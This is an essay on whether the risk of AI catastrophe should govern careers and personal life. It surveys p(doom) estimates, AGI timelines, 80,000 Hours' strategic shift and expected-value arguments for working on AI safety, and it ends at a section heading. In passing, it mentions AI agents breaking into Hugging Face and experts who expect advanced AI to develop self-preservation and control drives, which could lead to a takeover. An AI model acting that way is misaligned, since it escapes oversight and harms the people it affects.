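# Whether the Risk of AI Catastrophe Should Dominate a Person's Career and Life

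## What people believe about AI risk and which choices it touches

Some people who build, study or read about artificial intelligence (AI) think it may kill everyone, perhaps within a decade or two. Some of them have concluded that working against this danger should come before any other cause, and a few base decisions about saving money, studying or having children on the same belief. Critics, many of whom share the worry, reply that it does not follow that this work should come first.

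Students tend to face the question as a practical decision. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a student considers leaving a degree to work on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing disasters. The student's four main reasons for leaving are the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon, the quality of the education, "relative competence", and the time that classes and exams take from other projects. Only the first is about AI itself, since poor teaching and lack of time would also be reasons to leave for a start-up.

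A computer science student due to graduate in 2028 asked something similar on the EA Forum, in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*. The student wants to help with AI safety but doubts they could be a "genius AI researcher", could not finish a doctorate before 2031, and expects AI to make programming jobs much harder for new graduates to get. The post mixes two worries that are easy to confuse, one about the world and one about earning a living.

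### The terms

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and "timelines" are estimates of when AGI, or something more powerful, will arrive. The EA in "EA Forum" stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members focus heavily on cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems, such as AI risk and global poverty, to decide which should get additional time or money.

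Timelines depend on what a forecaster counts as AGI. The computer science student had cited a 2030 date from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Someone who replied warned that the Metaculus question resolves once a model passes four hard benchmarks, none of which requires it to remember things and act coherently over weeks, as an ordinary office job does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a stricter test. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert's median date is 2050.

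People who lead AI safety organisations expect AGI much sooner. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 people answered in February 2026, found a median date of 2033, seventeen years earlier than the panel's. Its definition of AGI included manual work, which several respondents said pushed their dates later, so the definition probably does not explain the gap. The choice of respondents may explain more. As one commenter on the survey pointed out, someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to become an AI safety leader.

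### Why "20%" means little by itself

Elon Musk has put p(doom) at around 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the same figure for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Neither source gives a date with the number.

Suppose the 20% covers the years to 2100 and the danger is the same every year. The hazard rate, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before, is then about 0.3%, and the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years is about 3%. If the 20% covers only the next ten years, the hazard rate is 2.2%, about seven times higher. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is constant, but the calculation shows roughly how much the annual risk depends on the period the 20% covers.

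People also misstate the dates of forecasts when they repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was over 10% "within the next decade". About a week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted this correctly but then described it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

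People also differ on what counts as doom. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In the discussion under the survey of AI safety leaders, a commenter posting as Buck put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Buck mostly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about the consequences. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and that there is a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years of it. Buck could therefore accurately report a p(doom) of about 35% if doom means takeover, or about 9% (35% × 25%) if it means extinction.

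The number moves again with the speed of progress that a forecaster has in mind. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these is 125 times the lowest, for the same event and the same panel. (The panel answered in May and June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so its members may think differently now.)

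A longer horizon and a broader definition of harm can shrink disagreement about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which sceptical and worried forecasters differed by about 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

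### The range of estimates

Published estimates of the risk range from about zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI carries many real risks. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean Metaculus estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 points. Axios gives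 estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but no date for either. The AI safety leaders' median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it more than 50% likely that "we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Shendruk lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at over 80% and Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%.

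Nobody measured these probabilities. Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", and Shendruk objects that extinction, unlike rain or plane crashes, has no past record from which to calculate a rate. The estimates seem to vary because people picture AI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those emailed, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think people overstate the catastrophic risks, and believe someone can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Those in the second expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The least worried experts knew least about the concepts of AI safety, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with ordinary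 machine learning.

The estimates still have some use, since people have to act on some view. But a life plan that makes sense if the risk is 25% and not if it is 5% depends on a difference that nobody can currently measure.

### Three claims that people run together

A person can believe that AI risk deserves more workers than it has without believing that working on it is the best use of most altruists' careers. A stronger claim than either is that the danger should override personal life as well, so that one cause settles choices of every kind, including those about rest, money, study and family. This last position can be called "single-minded focus."

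A person with a modest p(doom) can still accept the case for more people working on AI safety. In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise the institute that Tsimerman then founded, although he does not know how worried to be. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This argument assumes that mathematicians would in fact make a difference of roughly that size.

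Getting from there to a conclusion about most altruists' careers requires comparing work on AI risk with everything else those people might do. It also requires judging their marginal effect (the difference one more person makes given what others already do) and their personal fit (how well they would do the job compared with others who could do it). The AI safety leaders broadly agreed that their field is short of talent rather than money, but one of them said that experienced people who can start and lead organisations matter much more than further junior recruits. If that is right, a second-year undergraduate may do little to relieve the shortage. A student organiser, writing in *College life with short AGI timelines*, would ask "Drop out to do what?" of friends who were thinking of leaving university.

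To justify single-minded focus, someone must also show that giving up sleep, savings or a family produces more safety, and that a person ought to give them up if it does. A high p(doom) establishes neither. Evidence that the danger is large bears mainly on whether the field needs more workers, yet people often treat it as settling how a person should live. Some treat any estimate above 10% as enough to decide what everyone must do.

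Gowers admits that he had put off thinking about AI risk because he feared the responsibilities that might come with an answer. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. That feeling is natural, but he couldn't work out from the 30% alone how much he could reduce the risk, or what he should give up in order to try. Expecting a high number to bring an unlimited duty can also give a person a motive not to look at the evidence, as it did for a while with Gowers.

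### What to do for the world, and what to do for oneself

In their post, the computer science student asks both an altruistic question (what should I do for the world?) and a prudential one (how should I plan my own life, if the future may be short or very different?). Some people ask only the prudential question. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student expects AI to do the same "brain work" faster, better and cheaper by graduation in 2027, and plans to qualify for a manual job instead. This reasoning depends only on timelines, so the student would face the same problem even with a p(doom) of zero.

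One reply came from a person who had left university because of AI and advised against it. The person wrote that forecasts differ, and that someone who puts personal wellbeing first should stay prepared for a slow timeline. An altruist might accept being badly placed if AI comes slowly in return for being useful if it comes fast and others have little time to help. But because the student has only one life, that could be a poor trade for the student's own wellbeing.

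A high p(doom) affects the choice of altruistic work differently from the planning of one's own life. An altruist needs to know how much a given piece of work would lower the risk, and the level of the risk is a poor guide to that. At Yampolskiy's 99.99% there may be almost nothing anyone can do, while at 5% a capable group might remove a fifth of the danger, or none of it. In planning one's own life, one's effect on the risk is close to nil, and the level and timing of the risk matter instead. If a 20% risk is spread over the years to 2100 at a constant annual rate, as in the calculation above, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the next ten years is 97%. That is high enough to make a degree worth wanting, at least as far as extinction is concerned.

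The definition of doom also affects the two questions differently. For someone who cares about humanity's long future, permanent disempowerment may be nearly as bad as extinction, but the same person might live through it to ninety and need something to live on. Sometimes the same act seems to answer both questions. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reported that Alice Blair left MIT fearing she might not live to graduate, and that she now works at the Center for AI Safety.

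### Kinds of evidence

Career advisers have published a lot of guidance, but some of them want more people working on AI risk, and they can seldom show how the people they advised would have fared otherwise. Expected-value arguments, which multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, make their assumptions explicit, but the most important one, how much one more person lowers the risk, is a guess. Moral philosophers can work out what a principle about sacrifice implies and still disagree about whether to accept it. First-person accounts give the most detail on what it is like to reorganise a life around AI risk, but they come from people who chose to write about it and who do not yet know how things will turn out. Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)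 reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a median of around 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, whereas AI researchers gave 5% in response to a similar question in 2023. Training programmes record how many participants found jobs, but not how much their work reduced the risk. Earlier groups that expected the end of the world were all wrong, but nobody would have been left to study a group that was right. Psychologists can test in a laboratory whether strong concern narrows judgement, but they usually use short tasks with small stakes, which differ greatly from choosing a career.

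## What career advisers say to people who fear AI catastrophe

Much of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find careers that do a lot of good and has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. In *The case for prioritising AI risks* (2025), co-founder Benjamin Todd argues for changing jobs to work on those risks. He thinks there is a real chance that AI will cause explosive technological and economic change within five years, which would raise the risk of war between the United States and China, of a small group seizing power, and of humans losing control of AI. Yet fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing these dangers, while millions work on problems like cancer and climate change. Todd concludes that if someone can find a role that fits them and helps reduce the dangers, taking it is probably the best thing they can do in expectation.

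Todd also thought that switching was fairly easy. 80,000 Hours listed over 300 open jobs, and he wrote that because few people have deep expertise in the field, a newcomer could often find work after about 100 hours of reading and talking to people. He was more guarded in May 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours in an interview about his new book, also called *80,000 Hours*, that many of the jobs are "very competitive".

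Todd's newsletter archive lists what appears to be the same 2025 article under the title "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" His advice is less drastic than the title. He wants almost everyone who cares about impact to seriously consider working on AI risks, but he does not think everyone should do it. People may have good reason not to if they can't make a large change now, would be far better at a job in another field, find the arguments weak, or find the uncertainty about how to help too great.

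He also says that if transformative AI has not arrived in five years, a person can return to their old path, having learned about a technology that matters anyway. This is probably true for a programmer, but someone who gives up a tenure-track post or a place in a medical school may not be able to get it back.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in other fields. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman announced a change in that approach. The organisation now thought that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, and 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people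 influence them in time.

It therefore planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, spend less effort on building the effective altruism community, and publish very little on other subjects. Its job board would still list other roles but would be more selective about them. Old articles would stay online but might be displayed less prominently. The staff wanted to judge work by how much it would help AI go well, so work on other dangers could still qualify if it bore on AI, as some work on engineered pandemics does.

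In the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its own website, 80,000 Hours wrote that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve AGI, but that some people trying to maximise their impact should still work on something else. Both can be true, because even if most of the best jobs are in one field, a particular person, such as an experienced malaria researcher, may do more good by staying in their current field.

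The announcement drew objections on the EA Forum. A commenter whom the staff addressed as Rocky was excited about the new direction but "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. Rocky thought smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers adviser with thirteen years of refinement and trust, and wanted 80,000 Hours to set up a separate organisation for AGI instead. Rocky also argued that the change might be a mistake even for people who worry mainly about AI, because if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those experts believe in short timelines.

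In reply, an 80,000 Hours staff member said the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one. Its immediate problem was what to do with its existing staff and website, since the site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. The staff member agreed that a narrower focus could lose some of the old audience and might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI, but thought that staying broad would mean missing other people and failing to say what the staff believed. In mid-2026 the menu on the 80,000 Hours site still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems."

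A newcomer to effective altruism, writing in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, thought 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI might be justified but disliked the lack of transparency and consultation. The change also made the organisation's job board less useful to people who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive. Conor Barnes, who answered questions about the board, explained that it selects roles for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and that people with no firm view would find more variety elsewhere. Someone still deciding whether to work on AI should probably look at more than one board.

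Another forum reader wanted 80,000 Hours to commit to reversing its decision if AI progressed more slowly than expected, for instance if models had not passed a specified benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had promised only to identify signs that its plan was going wrong, and said it would need fairly strong reasons to change course.

80,000 Hours later lengthened its timelines. After January 2026, it changed the phrase "AGI by 2030" on its website to "AGI within the next decade." In a footnote, it said it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gave neither period a probability above one half. The footnote gives no further reason, but forecasters in general had changed their minds. According to Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast, forecasts shortened sharply after OpenAI released its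 reasoning models o1 and o3, then lengthened again once people noticed the models' limitations.

80,000 Hours changed its wording but kept its strategy. This is defensible, because a few more years do not make AI safe or bring many more people into the field. But the extra years weaken Todd's argument for hurrying. In 2025 he wrote that the next five years were critical because the chance of building powerful AI was unusually high until around 2030 and would fall after that. 80,000 Hours now thinks powerful AI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before.

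Estimates soon moved the other way. Todd said in the May interview that he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026 and was shocked to hear several people with good forecasting records put the chance of AI automating its own research that year at 10%. A person who redesigned their career after each such change would get little done.

### How quickly to move, and at what age

In the interview, Todd describes three scenarios. In the fast one, the leading companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, as they predict, and AGI arrives by about 2030. In the medium one, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slow one, increasing the computing power behind AI becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

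Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fast scenario. They say it is the most dangerous because the world would be least prepared, and that each person working on the problem would matter more because there would be few of them. If AI progress turns out to be slower, people can change their plans. Todd counters that a student who has just started college can do very little by 2029. After ten years of working their way up in government, the student might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so they could do more good by betting on the medium scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

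Todd advises people to aim for a date somewhat later than the fast scenario, and he thinks most should not act as if "it's three years or nothing." He describes the best year as the point where the curve of a person's rising ability to help crosses the curve of their falling leverage, though where the curves cross depends on the units. If impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is falling. A 20-year-old's ability may grow by half in a year and a 45-year-old's by hardly anything, so Todd wants young people to plan for later dates and established professionals to concentrate on the fast scenario.

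In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, Todd gives rough ages for choosing between building skills and using them. People under 24 should usually build career capital, meaning skills, credentials and contacts that will make them more useful later, and finishing college can be a sensible way to do this. People over 30 should usually apply the skills they have, and those in between could do either. Asked whether people should "drop everything," Todd replies that even if AGI arrives in three to five years, good opportunities will probably continue for another one to ten, so people should plan for a period of 4 to 15 years. Spending a year to become 30% more productive is therefore probably worthwhile.

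Suppose a person does nothing useful during the year of training but is 30% more productive afterward. Over four years they would do 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 years' worth of work, slightly less than if they had started at once. Over fifteen they would do 14 × 1.3 = 18.2, a gain of about a fifth. So the training is worthwhile only if the period lasts longer than about four years and four months, or if the later years matter more than the earlier ones, as Todd thinks they do.

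Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate quoted by Futurism, said that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career." He is right about students who could already be doing useful work, but he leaves out how much more a graduate might do in each remaining year. For most undergraduates, that probably matters more than the lost years.

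In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a student organiser describes being enthusiastic about friends leaving college for full-time AI safety roles, but hesitant if they only planned to study alone and look for a job. College is a good "waiting room", the organiser argues, because students can keep applying without leaving a gap in their CV. Over three years, about ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI. The organiser stayed, partly because leaving would have made it hard to remain in the United States, but avoided nearly all time-consuming courses to make room for AI safety work. Despite expecting a very short career, they later regretted not taking more advanced statistics, which their job turned out to need.

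Others are more cautious about dropping out. One reply to the student who wrote *How do I plan my life* strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative, and suggested that a degree may become a more valuable signal to employers. The first-year student who wrote *Arguments for and against me dropping out* gave maturity and current responsibilities as two of the main reasons to stay, and worried about not yet being intellectually developed enough to contribute to such a hard problem.

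People who already have a trade get the clearest encouragement to quit. In a comment on *Dropping out isn't a plan*, an EA Forum reader supported programmers who leave their jobs to learn about AI safety, because it is "hard to have a better safety net than that," but thought that many students should stay where they are. A programmer's safety net depends on having programming jobs to go back to, and the student planning a career around 2028 already doubted that those jobs would exist.

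Todd's plan for a quick career change takes about three months and does not require resigning first. A person takes a short course on the field, decides whether they are best suited to research, policy, communications or running organisations, and asks potential employers what would make them a strong candidate in three months. Then they apply for as many jobs and fellowships as they can and, if they have time, do a small project to show employers. If nobody makes an offer, they can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in any field. They can also keep their present job and donate, explain the risks to others, or build political support for slowing AI down.

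Todd distinguishes only briefly between helping the world and looking after oneself. He thinks a student who could become a consultant should not normally train as a plumber to escape automation, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. He would give little support to the mathematics student who planned to leave university for a manual job, unless that student was already undecided between university and a trade.

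### Whether everyone should work on AI

A more sweeping argument, published on the EA Forum in 2022, is meant for longtermists, who believe that most moral value lies in the future. They want humanity to survive, and good things such as knowledge and happiness to grow as early and as fast as possible. According to the argument, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would either kill everyone, have goals unlike ours but do no great harm, or share our goals and speed up the growth of whatever we value. On this view, AI will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad, so hardly any future is "AI neutral," and most longtermists who put impact above everything else should work on AI.

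The harmless superintelligence looks fairly neutral, so the list of outcomes does not quite support the slogan. A larger problem is that AI could decide every possible future without a given person being able to change what it does. The 2022 argument accounts for differences in personal fit by counting many activities as work on AI, including politics, earning a lot of money, coaching researchers, studying psychology and writing realistic fiction about AGI. This makes it more plausible that nearly everyone could contribute, but it also makes the conclusion much less demanding, because many people could satisfy it without changing profession.

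Forum readers objected that someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might lower existential risk more by doing that than by working on AI. The reply was that nuclear war and pandemics are very unlikely to kill everyone, and perhaps a thousand survivors could rebuild the population. But one critic pointed out that a war that killed most people would still affect whether, when and how the survivors built AGI, so a longtermist can't dismiss nuclear war on those grounds alone.

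Under this argument, longtermists may still choose other work for personal reasons, because most people care about things besides impact and changing careers can require large sacrifices. But they should not persuade themselves that the work they prefer also does the most good.

Alexey Guzey argues in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* that nobody should make a career out of a danger like AI catastrophe. He borrows the writer Patrick McKenzie's observation that people assign a problem as a project if they want it solved and as a job if they don't. Guzey asks what would happen to Eliezer Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out to be safe. He also regrets that "scary thought experiments" drew in talented people at school or college who might otherwise have cured diseases. And he thinks that attention to a danger can increase it. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky probably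 did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by inspiring Altman to start OpenAI.

Guzey admits that the argument fails in one kind of case. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in ten years, working on it would be "amazing," because people would deal with a concrete problem and then move on. Those who expect AGI within ten years think they are in much the same position, so the disagreement depends on whether AI risk is real. Whether people earn a living from working on the risk can't settle that question, just as cancer is dangerous even though oncologists are paid to treat it.

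His point about incentives gives reason to doubt Todd's assurance that people can go back after five years. By then their salary, friends and reputation may all depend on their work on AI risk, so they could be slow to notice they were wrong. It would help to decide beforehand what evidence would make them leave, as the forum reader asked 80,000 Hours to do.

### Living with a high p(doom)

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an extremely pessimistic post about humanity's chances of surviving AGI, and within about two weeks several laboratories announced impressive new systems. Ruby Bloom wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) in response to the many LessWrong readers who were alarmed. Bloom told them to form their own view before copying anyone else's, to take weeks or months to come to terms with it if they needed to, and not to act rashly or encourage others to. Bloom said that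 even the people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, and that it was "okay" if some readers were not yet in a position to contribute. Bloom also warned against taking political action without consulting others. When many people could each take the same irreversible step, the person who takes it may be the one who has misjudged it most badly.

Three years later Bloom had become a parent and was close to despair, guessing that the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%. Bloom's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) compares the situation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. Bloom still recommends sleep, friends, family, hobbies, play and rest, because people work better when they enjoy some of their life and may lose sight of what they are trying to save if they enjoy none of it. Bloom adds that it makes sense to have some of the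 good things now because the future may never come, a reason that holds even if rest does nothing for a person's work.

Bloom thinks people should work harder and play less when they can see a clear way to make progress, and that sacrificing the present makes less sense when there is little hope. A rise in p(doom) can therefore be a reason to sacrifice less, if it comes from losing faith in the available remedies. But Bloom does not think a good person would retire to the countryside, because the future could be astronomically good and nobody can be certain that it is lost. One commenter preferred a short list of things to care about, with job first, family second and doom third, and deliberately left out "figuring out the most important thing and only doing that."

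Todd's interviewer asked him a similar question, about people who would rather enjoy themselves while they can. Todd agreed that the situation is frightening. He suggested concentrating on what one can change, and said he feels less stressed when he is doing his part.

### Whether anyone advises giving up a personal life

The table sets out what each text would have people do.

| Text | Change career? | How fast? | Give up what? | Exit condition? |
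|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 case | Yes, for people who find a role that fits | Soon, often after about 100 hours of preparation | Present job or field | Return if transformative AI has not come in five years |
| Todd's interview with 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Yes for many; others can donate or help from their present job | About three months; young people may need years to build skills | Present job, once there is an offer | Reassess after applying, and again after a year or two |
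| The "AI neutral" argument, 2022 | Yes, for most longtermists who put impact first | No timetable | Work on other causes | None, but personal reasons excuse a person |
| Guzey | No | Does not apply | Nothing | Solve a concrete problem, then move on |
| Bloom's 2022 and 2025 guides | Perhaps, after careful thought | No rush | Nothing in particular; keep rest, hobbies and family | None |
| *College life with short AGI timelines* | Leave college for a full-time role or research programme | When the offer comes | The degree | None |
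| Comment on *Dropping out isn't a plan* | Yes for programmers, no for many students | No timetable | A programming job | Go back to programming |

None of these writers openly advises anyone to give up sleep, savings, friendships or having children. Several encourage some people to leave a job or a degree program, usually when they have something better to go to. These texts are public, and people may give each other harsher advice in private.

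A reader could still infer a demand for personal sacrifice from some of this advice. 80,000 Hours gives little guidance on when a person has done enough if they want to do as much good as possible and helping with AI is the highest-impact thing they can do. Todd tells people to look after themselves, but only in a single line, and his reason is that the next ten years might be "a crazy time." Under the 2022 argument, people may put personal reasons first, but a conscientious person could easily read this as permission to do the wrong thing. However, neither text contains the further premise that a person ought to do as much good as they can.

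In a comment on Bloom's 2022 guide, a layperson who had long followed LessWrong wrote that most commenters there seemed to think everyone was going to die. The reader took this to mean that they should quit their job and "take out a bunch of loans" to rush through an advanced degree in machine learning, but had no way to judge whether the commenters were right. Bloom had just advised against rash action. Several people corrected the reader, explaining that charitable funders give grants for retraining, that many useful jobs don't require such a degree, and that a person should be quite convinced of the danger before borrowing money because of it. One of them allowed that the loans might be rational under some assumptions.

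Another commenter in the same discussion recognised the feeling. They saw good arguments for acting on AI risk and had no decisive reply to them, but suspected that reading the right blogs could have made them feel the same way about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering.

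## The expected-value argument for giving one's career to AI risk

The argument that such readers find hard to answer multiplies the harm an AI catastrophe would do by the difference one person could make to its probability. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who are alive now, and could prevent a vast number of later lives.
2. It is fairly likely, and may come within a few decades.
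3. Few people work on preventing it.
4. One more capable worker therefore lowers the probability slightly.
5. A slight reduction, multiplied by so large a harm, does more expected good than the same person could do in another career.
6. Someone who wants to do the most expected good should therefore work on AI risk.

People who state the argument briefly tend to leave out the claim that an extra worker would lower the risk. In the discussion under *Simplify EA pitches to "Holy shit, x-risk"*, one person found it "totally sufficient" that a problem had a 1% chance of causing extinction in their lifetime and that fewer than 500 people were working on it. Someone replied that a person also needs a good plan for lowering that chance. Some people in the field don't think most safety research lowers it, and many think incautious work could raise it.

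### How large the stake is

The best-known argument that the stakes are vast comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10^13 stars and ten billion people around each, it could hold 10^23 people at once. On these figures, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives, and far more if computers can run human minds.

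Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay in technological development that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that a utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally, whenever they live, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four."

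People with other moral views need not go so far. On a person-affecting view, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, but no reason to create extra happy people. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each living person's life. Bostrom considers a loss of that size comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, and says that someone with this view should work wherever they are best placed to help. The stakes become astronomical again if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement. But they would then also want the technology to arrive before they die of old age, so they would have to trade safety against speed.

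### A worked example

An example needs to count only the eight billion people alive today. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that expanding the field to 10,000 would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the field lowers the probability by the same amount. The numbers in these assumptions are invented.

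Expanding the field from 1,000 workers to n then lowers the risk by 0.02 × log₁₀(n/1,000). The next worker lowers it by roughly the derivative, 0.02/(2.303n). With 10,000 people already in the field, that is about 9 in 10 million, or some 7,000 expected lives saved in a population of eight billion.

Dividing the two-percentage-point reduction in risk equally among the 9,000 newcomers would credit each with saving about 18,000 lives in expectation. This average overstates the effect of those who joined last, because the first newcomer lowered the risk ten times as much as the last. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would lower the risk.

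The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs roughly $3,000 to $5,500 (cited in Hazem, 2026, *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*). At $4,000 a life, a donor who gives $50,000 a year for thirty years saves 375 people. The AI safety worker's expected total is almost 19 times that.

That lead can disappear quickly. The table applies three discounts, one after another.

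| Assumption | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| Worker of average ability joins a field of 10,000 | 7,000 |
| The worker is only 30% as productive as the average | 2,100 |
| There is a 70% chance that someone equally good would have done the job | 630 |
| There is a 20% chance that the work does harm, as large as the good it would otherwise do | 378 |
| Donor, for comparison | 375 |

The first two discounts use Hazem's figures. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person, and Hazem assumes that a new graduate starts at that level. Hazem calls the 30% chance of not being replaceable a judgement call. Unlike the other two discounts, the chance of harm can make the total negative. If that chance is q, the expected good is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it falls to zero at 50%, and above that the person should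 stay away.

Strong fit raises the estimate instead. A researcher who is three times as productive as the average, and whom nobody could replace, would save 21,000 expected lives on the same assumptions. The donor could also fund AI safety work instead of malaria nets. If the extra 9,000 people would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, every figure for the worker would fall to a tenth of its value.

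### One student's estimate

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety and starting a company in order to donate the profits. The estimate assumes a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, about 3.6 working years before AGI arrives, and a 5% relative cut in the risk for each doubling of research effort. It also raises the cost of saving a life to about $5,400, since AI might soon have saved the same child anyway, or might kill the child. A career in AI safety comes out equal to donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, or about $5.1 million a year. (Multiplying the inputs in the post gives nearer $9 million. A 7% cut per doubling, which Hazem mentions in a reply, would account for most of the difference.)

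Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A month later, a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem could not say where the lower figure had come from, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33.

The estimate is also less sceptical than it looks, because Hazem counts about 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born. Counting only the eight billion people alive now lowers the $13.6 million to about $1.2 million. That is still more than most graduates could donate in under four years, but a talented entrepreneur might donate that much.

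Several readers thought Hazem had left out the most important possibility, that safety work does harm. Yudkowsky wrote that the whole difficulty is making one's effect positive, because even worthless research takes up attention and exaggerated claims of progress feed false hope. Michael Dickens believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. He thinks no one should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. Another commenter cited a model whose default settings give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If harms and benefits are equally large, the expected good is 60% lower than if every effect were good. Hazem had not considered that safety work might do harm, and suggested allowing a 10% chance that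 it raises the risk.

### Why one person does not divide their effort

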